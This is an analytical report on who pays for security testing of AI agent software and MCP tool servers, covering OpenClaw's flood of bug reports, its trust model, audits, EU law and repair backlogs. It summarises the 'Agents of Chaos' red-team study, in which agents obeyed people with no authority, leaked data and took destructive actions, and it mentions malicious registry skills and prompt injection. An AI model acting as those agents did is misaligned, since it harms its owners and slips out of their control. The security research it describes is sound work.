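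Paying for the reports would have been expensive. At GitHub's public bounty rates, the 14 published critical advisories would have cost $140,000, and the other 521 would have cost at least $130,000, even if all were low severity. That is at least $270,000 for less than four months of reports, more than a fifth of what Alpha-Omega spent on all its audits in 2025.

The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical (87%) as invalid, compared with 54% of the rest. Reporters can suggest a severity when they file, and finding a critical flaw earns more recognition than finding a medium one. Maintainers still can't safely leave critical reports until last, because 14 of them were real.

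Steinberger says the number of new reports later fell significantly as the team hardened the software. Some reporters may also have lost interest or learned that the maintainers were rejecting their kind of report.

### How a written trust model sorts reports

Many of the invalid reports described things that OpenClaw is supposed to do. Steinberger's examples include complaints that the agent runs commands and that plugins execute code. An agent that couldn't run commands would be of little use, so the maintainers needed a way to distinguish flaws from intended behavior.

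OpenClaw has a trust model, a document that sets out who may do what and which limits the software promises to enforce. OpenClaw assumes each installation has one trusted person and treats anyone who can change its settings as that person. It advises people who don't trust each other to use separate installations. It gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other code on the machine. A valid report must show that someone got past a limit, for example by loading a plugin without permission or escaping a sandbox.

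Under these rules, a maintainer can quickly close a report that a plugin reads files after its owner installs it. The flaw AISLE found in OpenClaw's phone extension is different because it let callers bypass a limit the software was supposed to enforce.

According to OpenClaw, the policy also excludes attacks that consist only of prompt injection. This is a reasonable rule for sorting bug reports, since such attacks can rarely be traced to a faulty line of code. But an attack on someone's mailbox does the same harm whether or not the maintainers call it a vulnerability. A low count of valid reports is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to use.

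OpenClaw's maintainers both wrote the rules and judged the reports, and they had good reason to want a short list of flaws. Triage can also go wrong without that motive, as it did with Cyata's first report about Anthropic's Git server. Some of the 746 rejected reports may also have described real flaws. An independent reviewer could check this by judging a random sample of about 50, both under OpenClaw's own rules and by whether an ordinary user could be harmed.

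### The dispute over "Agents of Chaos"

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents. The agents had lasting memory, could run commands and were connected to live communication channels. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, the failures included obeying people with no authority over the agent, disclosing sensitive data, taking destructive actions and allowing partial takeover of the system.

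Steinberger accepts that the failures were ugly but objects to how the paper presented them. He says the researchers ran OpenClaw with administrator powers, broad access to commands, no sandbox and its guardrails disabled, then wrote as if this were the default setup. The paper later added a short note about the guardrails. He also argues that anyone who shares an agent with strangers is sharing its tools with them, and calls this "the design, not a hidden auth bug".

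He is right that the study can't show how often an ordinary installation fails. His complaint about the missing sandbox is weaker. According to OpenClaw's own policy, sandbox mode is off by default, and commands then run directly on the host machine. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code in August but left that off by default too, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Register article.

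Stricter defaults would frustrate some users. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that when they tightened the restrictions on what the agent could reach, users complained. Steinberger has to weigh those complaints against a risk many users may not understand.

The argument about sharing may also become harder to defend. Version 2.0 introduced sessions in which several people work with the same agent, and OpenClaw now promotes a feature called Multiplayer. If the project encourages people to share an agent, it will need to promise some limits between users, and reports that those limits fail will be valid.

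### What an invited audit found

Trail of Bits also tested OpenClaw, at the project's invitation, as part of Patch the Planet. According to HackerOne's announcement, OpenAI funds the programme, so neither OpenClaw nor its users paid for the work directly.

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports that the engineers confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. OpenClaw fixed all the flaws that needed fixing and included the fixes in its stable releases.

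Several of the flaws came from how parts of the program fit together, which makes them easy to miss when reading one function at a time. Permissions sometimes failed to carry over when one request led to several steps. The software used more than one internal name for the same thing, which can let a request bypass a rule that covers only one of the names. In other cases it checked one resource and then acted on another. A long-running task could keep its access after the owner had withdrawn it.

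| | Outside reports | Trail of Bits audit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 January to 30 April 2026 | Results published in September 2026 |
| Advisories filed | 1,309 | 27 |
| Accepted | 535 published | 24 flaws confirmed |
| Critical | 14 published | None |
| Who sorted the findings | OpenClaw's maintainers | Trail of Bits, then the maintainers |

As a rough comparison of workload, the maintainers received about 2.4 outside reports for every advisory they published, and about 1.1 advisories from the audit for every confirmed flaw. Each report from the auditors was therefore much more likely to be worth their time.

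The two acceptance rates don't show who was better at finding flaws, because Trail of Bits had already discarded its mistakes. Nobody has published how many suspected flaws its engineers and models rejected. The totals don't show it either, because anyone could file a report for 16 weeks, while the audit involved a small team, and neither group's hours are public.

The auditors found no critical flaws, which is encouraging, but they examined the software after the maintainers had repaired hundreds of flaws. An audit in January might have found several of the 14 critical ones. Outside reporters probably made the later audit's results look better, and they freed the auditors to look for subtler problems.

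OpenClaw also had enough people to act on the findings. Trail of Bits lists 2,055 reported issues across the 72 codebases in Patch the Planet, but maintainers have so far merged fixes for only 472 (23%). Another 1,376 have no patch yet.

### Who pays for OpenClaw's security

OpenClaw's support has grown quickly since the days when Steinberger published every release himself. It now has a non-profit foundation, and OpenClaw's launch announcement lists six full-time engineers and four other staff. At OpenSSF's rate, six engineers would cost $1.8 million a year, more than Alpha-Omega spent on over 60 audits in 2025. However, the engineers do much besides security.

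| Form of help | Main providers | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, GitHub's fund | Money for the foundation, in undisclosed amounts; up to $10,000 from GitHub's fund |
| Foundation staff | Six engineers | Development, repairs and releases |
| Companies' engineers | Tencent, Red Hat, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Trail of Bits | Full-time maintainers, code contributions, security advice and the audit |
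| Tools and computing | OpenAI, Blacksmith, Convex, Vercel, Cloudflare, GitHub | Model use, the Codex Security scanner, test machines and hosting |
| Volunteers | Maintainers and contributors, most with other jobs | Triage, patch review and help with releases |

The University of Michigan is the largest donor, but the announcement gives no amounts and doesn't separate security from other work. Readers therefore can't use it to calculate what OpenClaw's security costs or how much of the help is cash.

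Most of the companies have products that depend on OpenClaw. Microsoft built its Scout agents with OpenClaw's technology, and NVIDIA offers a package called NemoClaw that installs OpenClaw in a more secure environment. Red Hat also became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). It calls security while an agent is running "non-negotiable for enterprise adoption". These companies resemble the large firm in the invented example.

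That firm also decided what the auditors read, and something similar has happened with OpenClaw. Steinberger wrote on the project's blog that most of the hardening protects installations shared by several people against threats most users never face. Some of it removed features for people who run the agent on a single machine. He thought this was right because businesses now rely on the software. Ordinary users still get the other repairs for free, including many they would never have paid for.

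OpenAI has unusual influence over OpenClaw. It is a major donor, supplies the models and the scanner, pays for the audit programme, and employs Steinberger, who still makes the technical decisions. The foundation says OpenAI has committed to keeping the project independent, and support from OpenAI's competitors makes that easier to believe. But if OpenAI changed its priorities, OpenClaw would have to replace several kinds of help at once.

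All this attention attracts people with other motives. Koc told GitHub that some contributors copied other people's proposed changes to collect badges for accepted work, which the maintainers had treated as a sign that someone could be trusted. Jia Tan also built up trust to gain control of xz, but did so with real work. OpenClaw's maintainers now look for evidence that a contributor has tested a change and thought about it, such as screenshots or a record of the conversation with the AI tool.

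### Policing the skill registry

OpenClaw's trust model leaves its registry, ClawHub, to deal with malicious skills. A skill that a user installs can steal a password without breaking any limit that OpenClaw promised to enforce. The security consultancy NCC Group found skills that gave remote attackers command-line access to the machine running OpenClaw. Such skills have to be removed from ClawHub, because changing one function in OpenClaw would not stop the next one.

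Early in 2026, the project began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. NCC Group complained that the scans, which use language models, couldn't reliably tell detailed instructions from prompt injection and raised many false alarms.

A false warning can put users off a skill, so many authors appealed. In one month that spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Reviewing those appeals at 15 minutes each would have taken 115 hours. Someone has to do this work every month, and Convex and Tencent have both contributed to the registry's upkeep.

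The appeals don't show the scanner's error rate. In the comparison described earlier, three scanners between them flagged 35,600 ClawHub skills, so 460 authors is a small number by comparison. Many authors may never have noticed a flag or may have abandoned the skill.

The scanning didn't keep malicious skills out either. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that stole information from Mac computers. OpenClaw has since added NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner, cards that show what each skill does and where it came from, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner it says it tested against a benchmark before using. More scanners should catch more malicious skills, but each can also raise false alarms, and the team will have to handle the appeals.

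### Could a small project get the same help?

Most tool servers lack the two incentives that brought OpenClaw outside help. A CVE number for a flaw in a little-known mail server does little for anyone's career, and no large company sells a product that depends on that server. Nobody seems to have tested the 12 popular AI projects with no published flaws either, though they were much better known than a typical tool server. Even Node.js, which has far more users than most agent software, couldn't keep its bug bounty going.

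Maintainers of small projects occasionally hear from outsiders, as the maintainer of mail-mcp-bridge did. One maintainer can handle a single clear report with steps to reproduce the problem, but twelve reports a day would overwhelm almost any volunteer. It would therefore be a mistake to give a small project OpenClaw's publicity without its staff.

The trust model is the easiest part of OpenClaw's approach to copy. The maintainer of a mail server could write a page explaining that every incoming email may be hostile, that the server must never touch files outside its folder, and that only the mailbox's owner may send messages through it. A reporter could then see that deleting an outside folder counts as a flaw but reading the owner's mail on request does not. The page might take an afternoon to write. It would make reports easier to judge, including those from free AI scanners, though it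 wouldn't attract testers.

A bounty could attract testers if the sponsor also paid for sorting their reports. Suppose a sponsor covered 100 small tool servers, each received ten reports a year, and each report took an hour to check. That would take 1,000 hours a year, or half a full-time job. At OpenSSF's rate, it would cost $150,000 before any rewards, about the price of seven Alpha-Omega audits. One specialist could do the work for all 100 servers and would soon recognise the common mistakes. The sponsor could hold back part of each reward until the maintainer accepted a patch from the finder.

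## Can law or government make someone pay?

A bounty for small tool servers needs a sponsor who chooses to pay. A law can instead require someone to test the software, and a government can pay for testing.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) takes the first approach. It covers hardware and software on the EU market that connects to a device or network, and puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The product can be free, but the Act applies only if the supplier is engaged in a commercial activity. The clearest sign of commercial activity is charging a price. Other signs include using free software as a platform to sell other services, or demanding users' personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility.

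Sponsorship alone doesn't make a project commercial. A company can pay for a free project's audit, or lend it developers, without making the maintainer a manufacturer.

The rules on maintainers' own income are less clear. The Act treats donations above a project's costs, and support sold for more than it costs to provide, as possible signs of commercial activity. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is more lenient. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit even if donations exceed costs, and a maintainer can offer paid support separately. But the guidance isn't binding, so a court could be stricter.

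### What applies in December 2026

So far, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) only requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that since 11 September, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround. Severe incidents have similar deadlines. These reporting rules cover products already on sale, but they don't require anyone to look for flaws.

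The duty to test starts on 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer later changes them substantially. A security patch normally doesn't count as a substantial change, but a new feature that increases the risk can. Agent products gain features so often that many would probably lose the exemption quickly.

Foundations' duties also start in December 2027. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists foundations alongside manufacturers but doesn't give the later date.

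In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simpler digital rules. The proposal hadn't moved these deadlines by July 2026, when the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gave the same dates. A separate regulation sets out when national authorities may delay sharing a report with each other, but it doesn't change who has to report.

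### Who must test in three cases

The table shows the duties from December 2027 for a volunteer who publishes a free tool server on GitHub, a company that sells a downloadable product containing that server, and a foundation that hosts an agent framework.

| | Volunteer | Company | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Outside the Act | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
| Testing | None required | Regular tests of its whole product | None required |
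| Known flaws | No duty to fix | Must fix them, usually for at least five years | Must have a policy on handling them |
| Attacks on a flaw | No duty to report | Must report | Must report if involved in development |
| Fines under the Act | No | Yes | No |

The volunteer's position matches the MIT licence, under which the software comes with no warranty. According to Orrick, the free version stays outside the Act even if the volunteer also sells a paid one. So nobody has to test the server for people who install it themselves.

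The company has to test its product, including the volunteer's code inside it. It must also consider whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat the same ones every year. But it doesn't have to make the volunteer's server comply as a separate product. Like the large firm in the invented example, it has little reason to examine a web mode that its own product never uses.

Products must also be secure by default. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so a company selling a product built on it would probably have to turn the sandbox on or show that other protections are adequate.

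If the company finds a flaw in the volunteer's server, it must tell the volunteer, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. Permissive licences don't require this. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes the freedom to use established disclosure channels for this instead of a prescribed format. The volunteer still has to review the fix and publish a release, and nobody has to pay for that work.

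A foundation is a steward if it gives a project sustained support and ensures that it stays viable. A steward must document a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't have to buy an audit. Companies that give away a framework and sell hosting, as Manufact does with mcp-use, are harder to classify because two parts of the guidance could apply. The guidance treats a company as a steward for the free version of a product it also sells, but the guidance can also treat free software as commercial when the software earns money through another service.

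### Two gaps for agents

The Act generally does not cover software that customers use only over the internet. If a company ran the volunteer's mail server in its own data centre and sold access to an agent through a website, the Act would probably not require it to test either. The Act would apply if customers had to install an app that depended on remote software the company had developed. A separate EU directive imposes security duties on medium-sized and large cloud providers.

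The other gap concerns tool servers that users add themselves. The duty to check third-party code covers components that the manufacturer builds into its product. A company could sell an agent with no mail server and let customers choose one from a registry. It would have to consider this foreseeable use in its risk assessment, but EU law does not clearly require it to check every server a customer might install. A registry also does not become a distributor just by hosting the code. Many people get their tool servers this way, so there may be no one legally responsible for testing a large part of the software.

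### How much checking is enough?

Depending on the risk, a manufacturer can check a component by looking for a CE mark (the label for products that meet EU rules), reviewing its update history, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. A free tool server outside the Act won't have a CE mark. A database search is cheap, but it would find nothing about the 12 popular AI projects that nobody seems to have examined.

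Checking can also waste money when many companies use the same component. Suppose the 500 firms in the invented example all sold products containing the server, and each spent one day checking it. At OpenSSF's rate of about $1,150 a day, they would spend a total of $575,000 on brief checks of the same code, while one proper audit with fixes would cost $50,000.

Voluntary security attestation could reduce this duplication. The Act lets the Commission set up programmes for assessing free software against some or all of the Act's requirements, so that manufacturers can rely on the result. Developers, manufacturers, users and public bodies could all start or pay for an assessment. This would especially suit a widely used MCP development kit.

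The European Union gives the Commission this power but doesn't require the Commission to use it. Each firm would still prefer somebody else to pay. If the payer could choose the assessor, it might shop around for a lenient one, as sellers did under the Common Criteria.

### Compensation when software does harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A failure to supply security updates can make a manufacturer liable. Each member state has to pass national laws to apply the directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

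The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's server into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, can be liable for a defect in the server. The company can't use an "as is" clause in a licence to avoid an injured person's claim.

This gives sellers a limited financial reason to test free components. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If a commercial mail product contained mail-mcp-bridge and the path traversal flaw deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim, but a firm that lost $40,000 would not. Loss of privacy alone isn't enough, so if something like postmark-mcp copied people's messages, the directive would do little for them, though they might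 have claims under data protection law or a contract.

### Should commercial users bear the cost?

Sellers choose which free components to use and earn money from the result, while the volunteer may not know the product exists. Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud supports making the seller responsible, since American banks had less fraud when they had to refund customers. A duty on all sellers also weakens the incentive to release a product early and secure it later, because competitors face the same rules.

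Making volunteers liable would probably reduce testing. Someone who earns nothing from a mail server could avoid the risk by deleting it, leaving users with copies that nobody maintains.

One objection is that the rules will produce paperwork instead of repairs. Manufacturers must keep a written risk assessment, a list of components and technical documents, and they may ask maintainers for help. OpenSSF also expects manufacturers to contact projects when they trace an attack to an open-source component. If 500 firms each sent a volunteer maintainer a question that took five minutes to answer, the volunteer would need about 42 hours to reply to them all. Volunteers have no duty to reply, but it can be hard to ignore firms that use their software.

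The EU-funded OCCTET project aims to reduce the paperwork by providing free tools for listing components, dealing with vulnerabilities and preparing compliance documents (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare*). These tools mainly help the companies that have to comply. The paperwork objection is still overstated, because the Act also requires manufacturers to fix flaws and share their patches. Whether manufacturers do more than the minimum will depend on what the authorities check.

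Some companies might respond by using less open-source software or by withdrawing support from projects. It is too early to tell whether they will, because the main duties are a year away. Replacing widely used free code would be expensive, and the company would have to test its own replacement. Manufacturers are more likely to choose components from well-known projects with good records, leaving small tool servers with fewer commercial users who might fund them.

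The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the guidance doesn't clearly exempt companies that give occasional help from being classed as stewards. A cautious legal department might therefore stop an engineer from helping with a framework. The risk to the company is modest, since the definition of a steward requires sustained support and stewards face no fines under the Act.

A stronger objection is that the law is hard to enforce across borders. A manufacturer outside the EU may appoint a representative there, but doesn't have to. Importers must check foreign products, but someone who downloads software directly from a foreign seller may not be dealing with an importer. Authorities can pressure a large company with European offices and customers, but a small seller abroad could ignore them, and an attacker like the publisher of postmark-mcp certainly would.

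Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the compliance deadline and unaware of it. Many of them will have no duties under the act, but they need to know that before they agree to a company's demands.

There is a stronger case for making sellers pay than for making volunteers pay or leaving things as they are. But a legal duty on sellers can fund testing only for software that somebody sells. Testing for the many free servers that users install themselves has to be funded another way.

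### Direct public funding

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for open-source security directly. Its Bug Resilience Program funds audits through OSTIF, including reviews of curl, Ruby on Rails (a web framework) and Conda-Forge (a collection of software packages). These audits cost an average of about $390,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, less than the $500,000 a year that the Linux Foundation and its projects spend through OSTIF.

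None of the projects that OSTIF lists for the agency is agent software, partly because MCP appeared only in the last weeks of 2024. The agency's choices also suggest that it prefers established code that many other programs depend on. An MCP development kit would fit that description better than a single mail server.

The European Commission also lists the Next Generation Internet initiative among its existing schemes to support open source. Its plans include a voluntary EU assessment framework, which could help buyers compare projects but wouldn't by itself pay maintainers to fix anything. Governments could also spend fines collected under the Cyber Resilience Act on security. The Act's examples of such spending include training specialists and helping small businesses, but not paying maintainers.

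Some public money has already reached agent software through research grants, such as the US funding for Li and Gao's scan of tool servers. Such grants pay for finding flaws but usually leave repairs to the maintainers.

### Gold Eagle

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, on 14 July 2026. It collects reports from different industries, decides which are most urgent, and coordinates checks and patches using advanced AI models. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and that open-source software providers are taking part. Companies join voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

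Gold Eagle does not appear to provide money for maintainers. Poireault reports that the White House said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that Gold Eagle has no new budget. Government staff and participating companies might still contribute labour by checking reports or writing patches.

Gold Eagle could also save maintainers time by combining duplicate reports before passing them on. If half of the 70 messages OpenSSL receives each month were duplicates, removing them would save 70 hours a month, at two hours a message. But if Gold Eagle's models find many new flaws and its staff forward them without patches, maintainers will have more work.

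Small agent projects may not get even this help. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026) notes that the system isn't open to the public and that it's unclear who will be able to use it. The system's focus on critical infrastructure also makes it more likely to help OpenSSL than a volunteer's mail server.

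## Can testing and repair keep pace with adoption?

Developers are publishing and installing tool servers much faster than anyone is paying to audit them. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with just over 90 million in November 2025. Both authors are lead maintainers of the protocol, and their count comes from public package registries. Of the 5 billion downloads since MCP's launch, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year.

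The number of listed servers has also grown quickly. The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and listed 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026, according to gentic.news. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found 24,135 on 22 August, two and a half times as many as 90 days earlier. The registry gained about 195 servers a day over the last 39 of those days.

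AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) gives a much higher count of 78,140 servers on 5 December. If both counts are right, the registry has gained more than 500 servers a day since August. But AgentMarketIndex may count differently. In August, Kraishan found 72,606 published versions of only 21,643 servers, so counting versions as servers would more than triple the total. AgentMarketIndex says it removes duplicates, but its figure needs confirmation.

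Tool calls measure use better than downloads or listings do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls more than doubled in August and reached 98 times their January level. The foundation doesn't give the number of calls, so the growth may look large because it started from a small base. Still, it is good evidence that people are using MCP servers as well as publishing them.

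### Why the counts overstate use

Download counts can greatly overstate the number of users. Automated build and test systems often download every package again each time they run, so one company can account for thousands of downloads a month. AgentMarketIndex treats its install counts as an upper limit on MCP use, because people may install a package for unrelated reasons. Color-space, a general-purpose library with 3.5 million installs in 30 days, ranks seventh in the index. Two of Amazon's servers have the same count, 1,289,880, probably because both listings name the same package.

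Many registry entries don't work. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers that users install locally through npm and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 48.8% started and answered, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start. Some of those failures may have been temporary.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried 179 listed addresses for servers that run on the internet, and 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) judged 49.1% of 17,630 marketplace entries valid. The rest were abandoned projects, placeholders or otherwise unusable.

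August's registry listed 24,135 servers. If between 42.5% and 62% of them worked, counting those that only needed credentials, that makes about 10,000 to 15,000 working servers. The total excludes companies' private servers, which don't appear in public registries, and it has probably risen since.

Use is also concentrated. AgentMarketIndex could measure installs for 24,806 listings. The top ten had 65% of those installs, and the top 200 had 85%.

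### What testing them would cost

If there are 10,000 working tool servers, auditing them all at $20,000 each, roughly what Alpha-Omega paid on average in 2025, would cost $200 million. That is about 28 times Alpha-Omega's total spending that year. The audits would take about 670 person-years of specialists' time at OpenSSF's rate, and finishing them at Alpha-Omega's pace of 60 a year would take about 167 years.

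The registry would keep growing in the meantime. At the rate Afsar measured, 60 audits would cover the servers added in about seven hours.

Auditing the 500 most used servers would cost $10 million and take a little over eight years at 60 audits a year. Auditing the top 200 would cost $4 million. The money plausibly exists, since the Agentic AI Foundation should collect more than $10 million a year in minimum dues. Some of these servers also belong to companies, such as Amazon, that can pay for their own audits. But choosing by popularity would miss less-used servers with sensitive access, such as a mail server that can access the mailboxes of all 300 of its users.

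Funders can also use cheaper methods, and they have costs beyond the first audit. The table prices each step separately.

| Step | 10,000 servers | 500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| One full audit each | $200 million | $10 million |
| Short rechecks of later versions | $47 million | $2.4 million |
| One automated scan each | $5,000 | $250 |
| Checking the scan's warnings | $490,000 | $25,000 |
| Fixing the serious flaws it finds | $1.8 million | $88,000 |

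Rechecks are necessary because an audit covers only one version. Kraishan's August census contains an average of 3.4 versions per server, all published within a year. At $2,000 for each version after the first, rechecks would add almost a quarter to the cost of the audits. A funder could save money by starting with servers that changed their description or destination but kept the same identifiers, because Kraishan found that their odds of a high-severity warning were about three times as high.

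The estimate takes the price of a scan, $0.50, from Tencent's scanner and the rate of warnings from Kraishan's, which raised 4,719 warnings across 14,353 servers. At that rate, 10,000 servers would produce about 3,300 warnings. If someone spent an hour on each, checking them would cost almost 100 times as much as the scan.

Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of servers have a real high-severity problem, mostly tools that anyone on the network can reach without logging in. That would be 760 of the 10,000 servers. The table is based on two days' work for each repair.

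Scanning, checking and fixing would therefore cost about $2.3 million, a little over 1% of the price of the audits. It would be much less thorough than the audits, because pattern-based scanners miss most design mistakes and can't predict how an agent will respond to a malicious email. But a single large donor could afford it, and nearly all the money would pay for people's time rather than for scanning.

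### How many reported flaws get fixed

Two large AI-assisted programmes publish running totals, but they cover open source in general, and very little of the software is for agents. The totals therefore show how quickly maintainers can handle reports rather than how safe tool servers are.

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The share patched doubled, but the number without a known patch almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

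Many reports were recent, so maintainers did not necessarily ignore the 88% that remained unpatched. A maintainer who received a report on 31 October had only two days to fix the flaw before the count. Comparing November's patches with May's reports is one way to allow for this. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Recent reports therefore explain part of the low share of patched flaws, but probably not all of it.

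Other problems affect the totals in both directions:

- Maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic or publishing an advisory, which makes the patched share too low.
- Most of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist and need no patch.
- Before the November update, Anthropic found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. May's total may include duplicates too, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable.
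- A maintainer may accept that a bug is real but decide that it isn't worth fixing.

Anthropic also defines "patched" in two ways. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when maintainers have created and released a fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that the fix is in the project's code but not yet in a version users can install. Neither definition indicates how many users have installed the fix.

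Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, or 71%. The longest delay comes between acknowledgment and patch.

Patch the Planet's totals help explain that delay. By November, Trail of Bits listed patches for only 679 of the 2,055 issues. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 issues, which is 70% of those with a patch and 23% of the total, and the other patches were still open. The programme moved quickly at first, with 37 code changes accepted and 27 still open by 22 June (Trail of Bits, 2026). These figures suggest that maintainers will usually accept a good patch, but that too few people are available to write them. The engineers may have started with the easiest fixes, though, so the 1,376 issues without a patch could take longer.

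### A pilot that sent fewer reports

GitHub and Microsoft have tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Two of the six, AutoGPT and FastMCP, are agent software. The others are the image editor ImageMagick, the networking library Netty, and Caddy and Express, which developers use to run websites.

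A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced each remaining problem by hand and worked out a solution before anyone wrote to the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), a far higher share than in Anthropic's programme or Patch the Planet. The checking and suggested fixes probably helped, but the six projects were also unusually well prepared, because all came from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund and their maintainers had already had security training. There was no comparison group to separate these effects. 商傳媒 gives results only for the six projects together, so AutoGPT and FastMCP may have done better or worse than the others.

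The pilot saved maintainers many hours of reading. An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 99 reports take about 50 to 99 hours. If GitHub had forwarded 2,000 raw findings instead, they would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

The researchers' labour is harder to price because "two days" could mean two days' work by one person or by each of the seven. At OpenSSF's rate, the manual checks cost between $2,300 and $16,000 per project, or about $250 to $1,800 for each flaw fixed. Checking 500 tool servers this way would cost between $1.2 million and $8 million. The lower end seems more likely because a small tool server should take less time than Netty. These figures leave out the scanning, the work of GitHub's team and the maintainers' own time.

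Only 14 of the 55 fixes were in a released version by 15 November. The other 41 were available to the developers but not yet to most users.

### Does cheap AI testing remove the funding problem?

Some recent results suggest that testing could keep pace with adoption. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour run in which Chainguard's Athena system, using Anthropic's Mythos model, validated over a dozen flaws in one open-source project. Most of them let an attacker run code without logging in. Chainguard sells the system, but the result is consistent with what other testers have found. When a search takes hours instead of weeks, a single user may be willing to pay for it, as in the invented example when the price of an audit fell below $1,000.

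AI can also reduce the work of repairing flaws. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said the reports "came with working patches that only needed minor tweaks". Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that once curl's maintainers have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. If models become good enough at confirming flaws too, a maintainer might only have to approve a tested patch.

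For now, though, much of the work has moved to maintainers. In the same talk, Stenberg says reports are easy to generate but hard to process, and rarely contain fixes. Assessing one takes hours to days, and better reports take longer because they raise real technical questions.

Other open-source projects are also receiving more security reports. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some now get hundreds at once. Many of the senders can't answer the maintainers' questions because an AI agent found the flaw. Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, cites 88,601 CVE records published between January and 29 October 2026, up 125% on the same period in 2025. Most people who handle open-source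 reports are unpaid.

The OpenJS Foundation's team, which assigns CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects, paused all security operations from 17 September to 6 October. Express, one of the projects in GitHub's pilot, joined the break. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that the team had already published 34 CVE records that September, its highest monthly total so far, and will probably take another break around the end of the year. No emergency arose during the pause, but a security system that depends on nothing urgent happening for three weeks is clearly short of staff.

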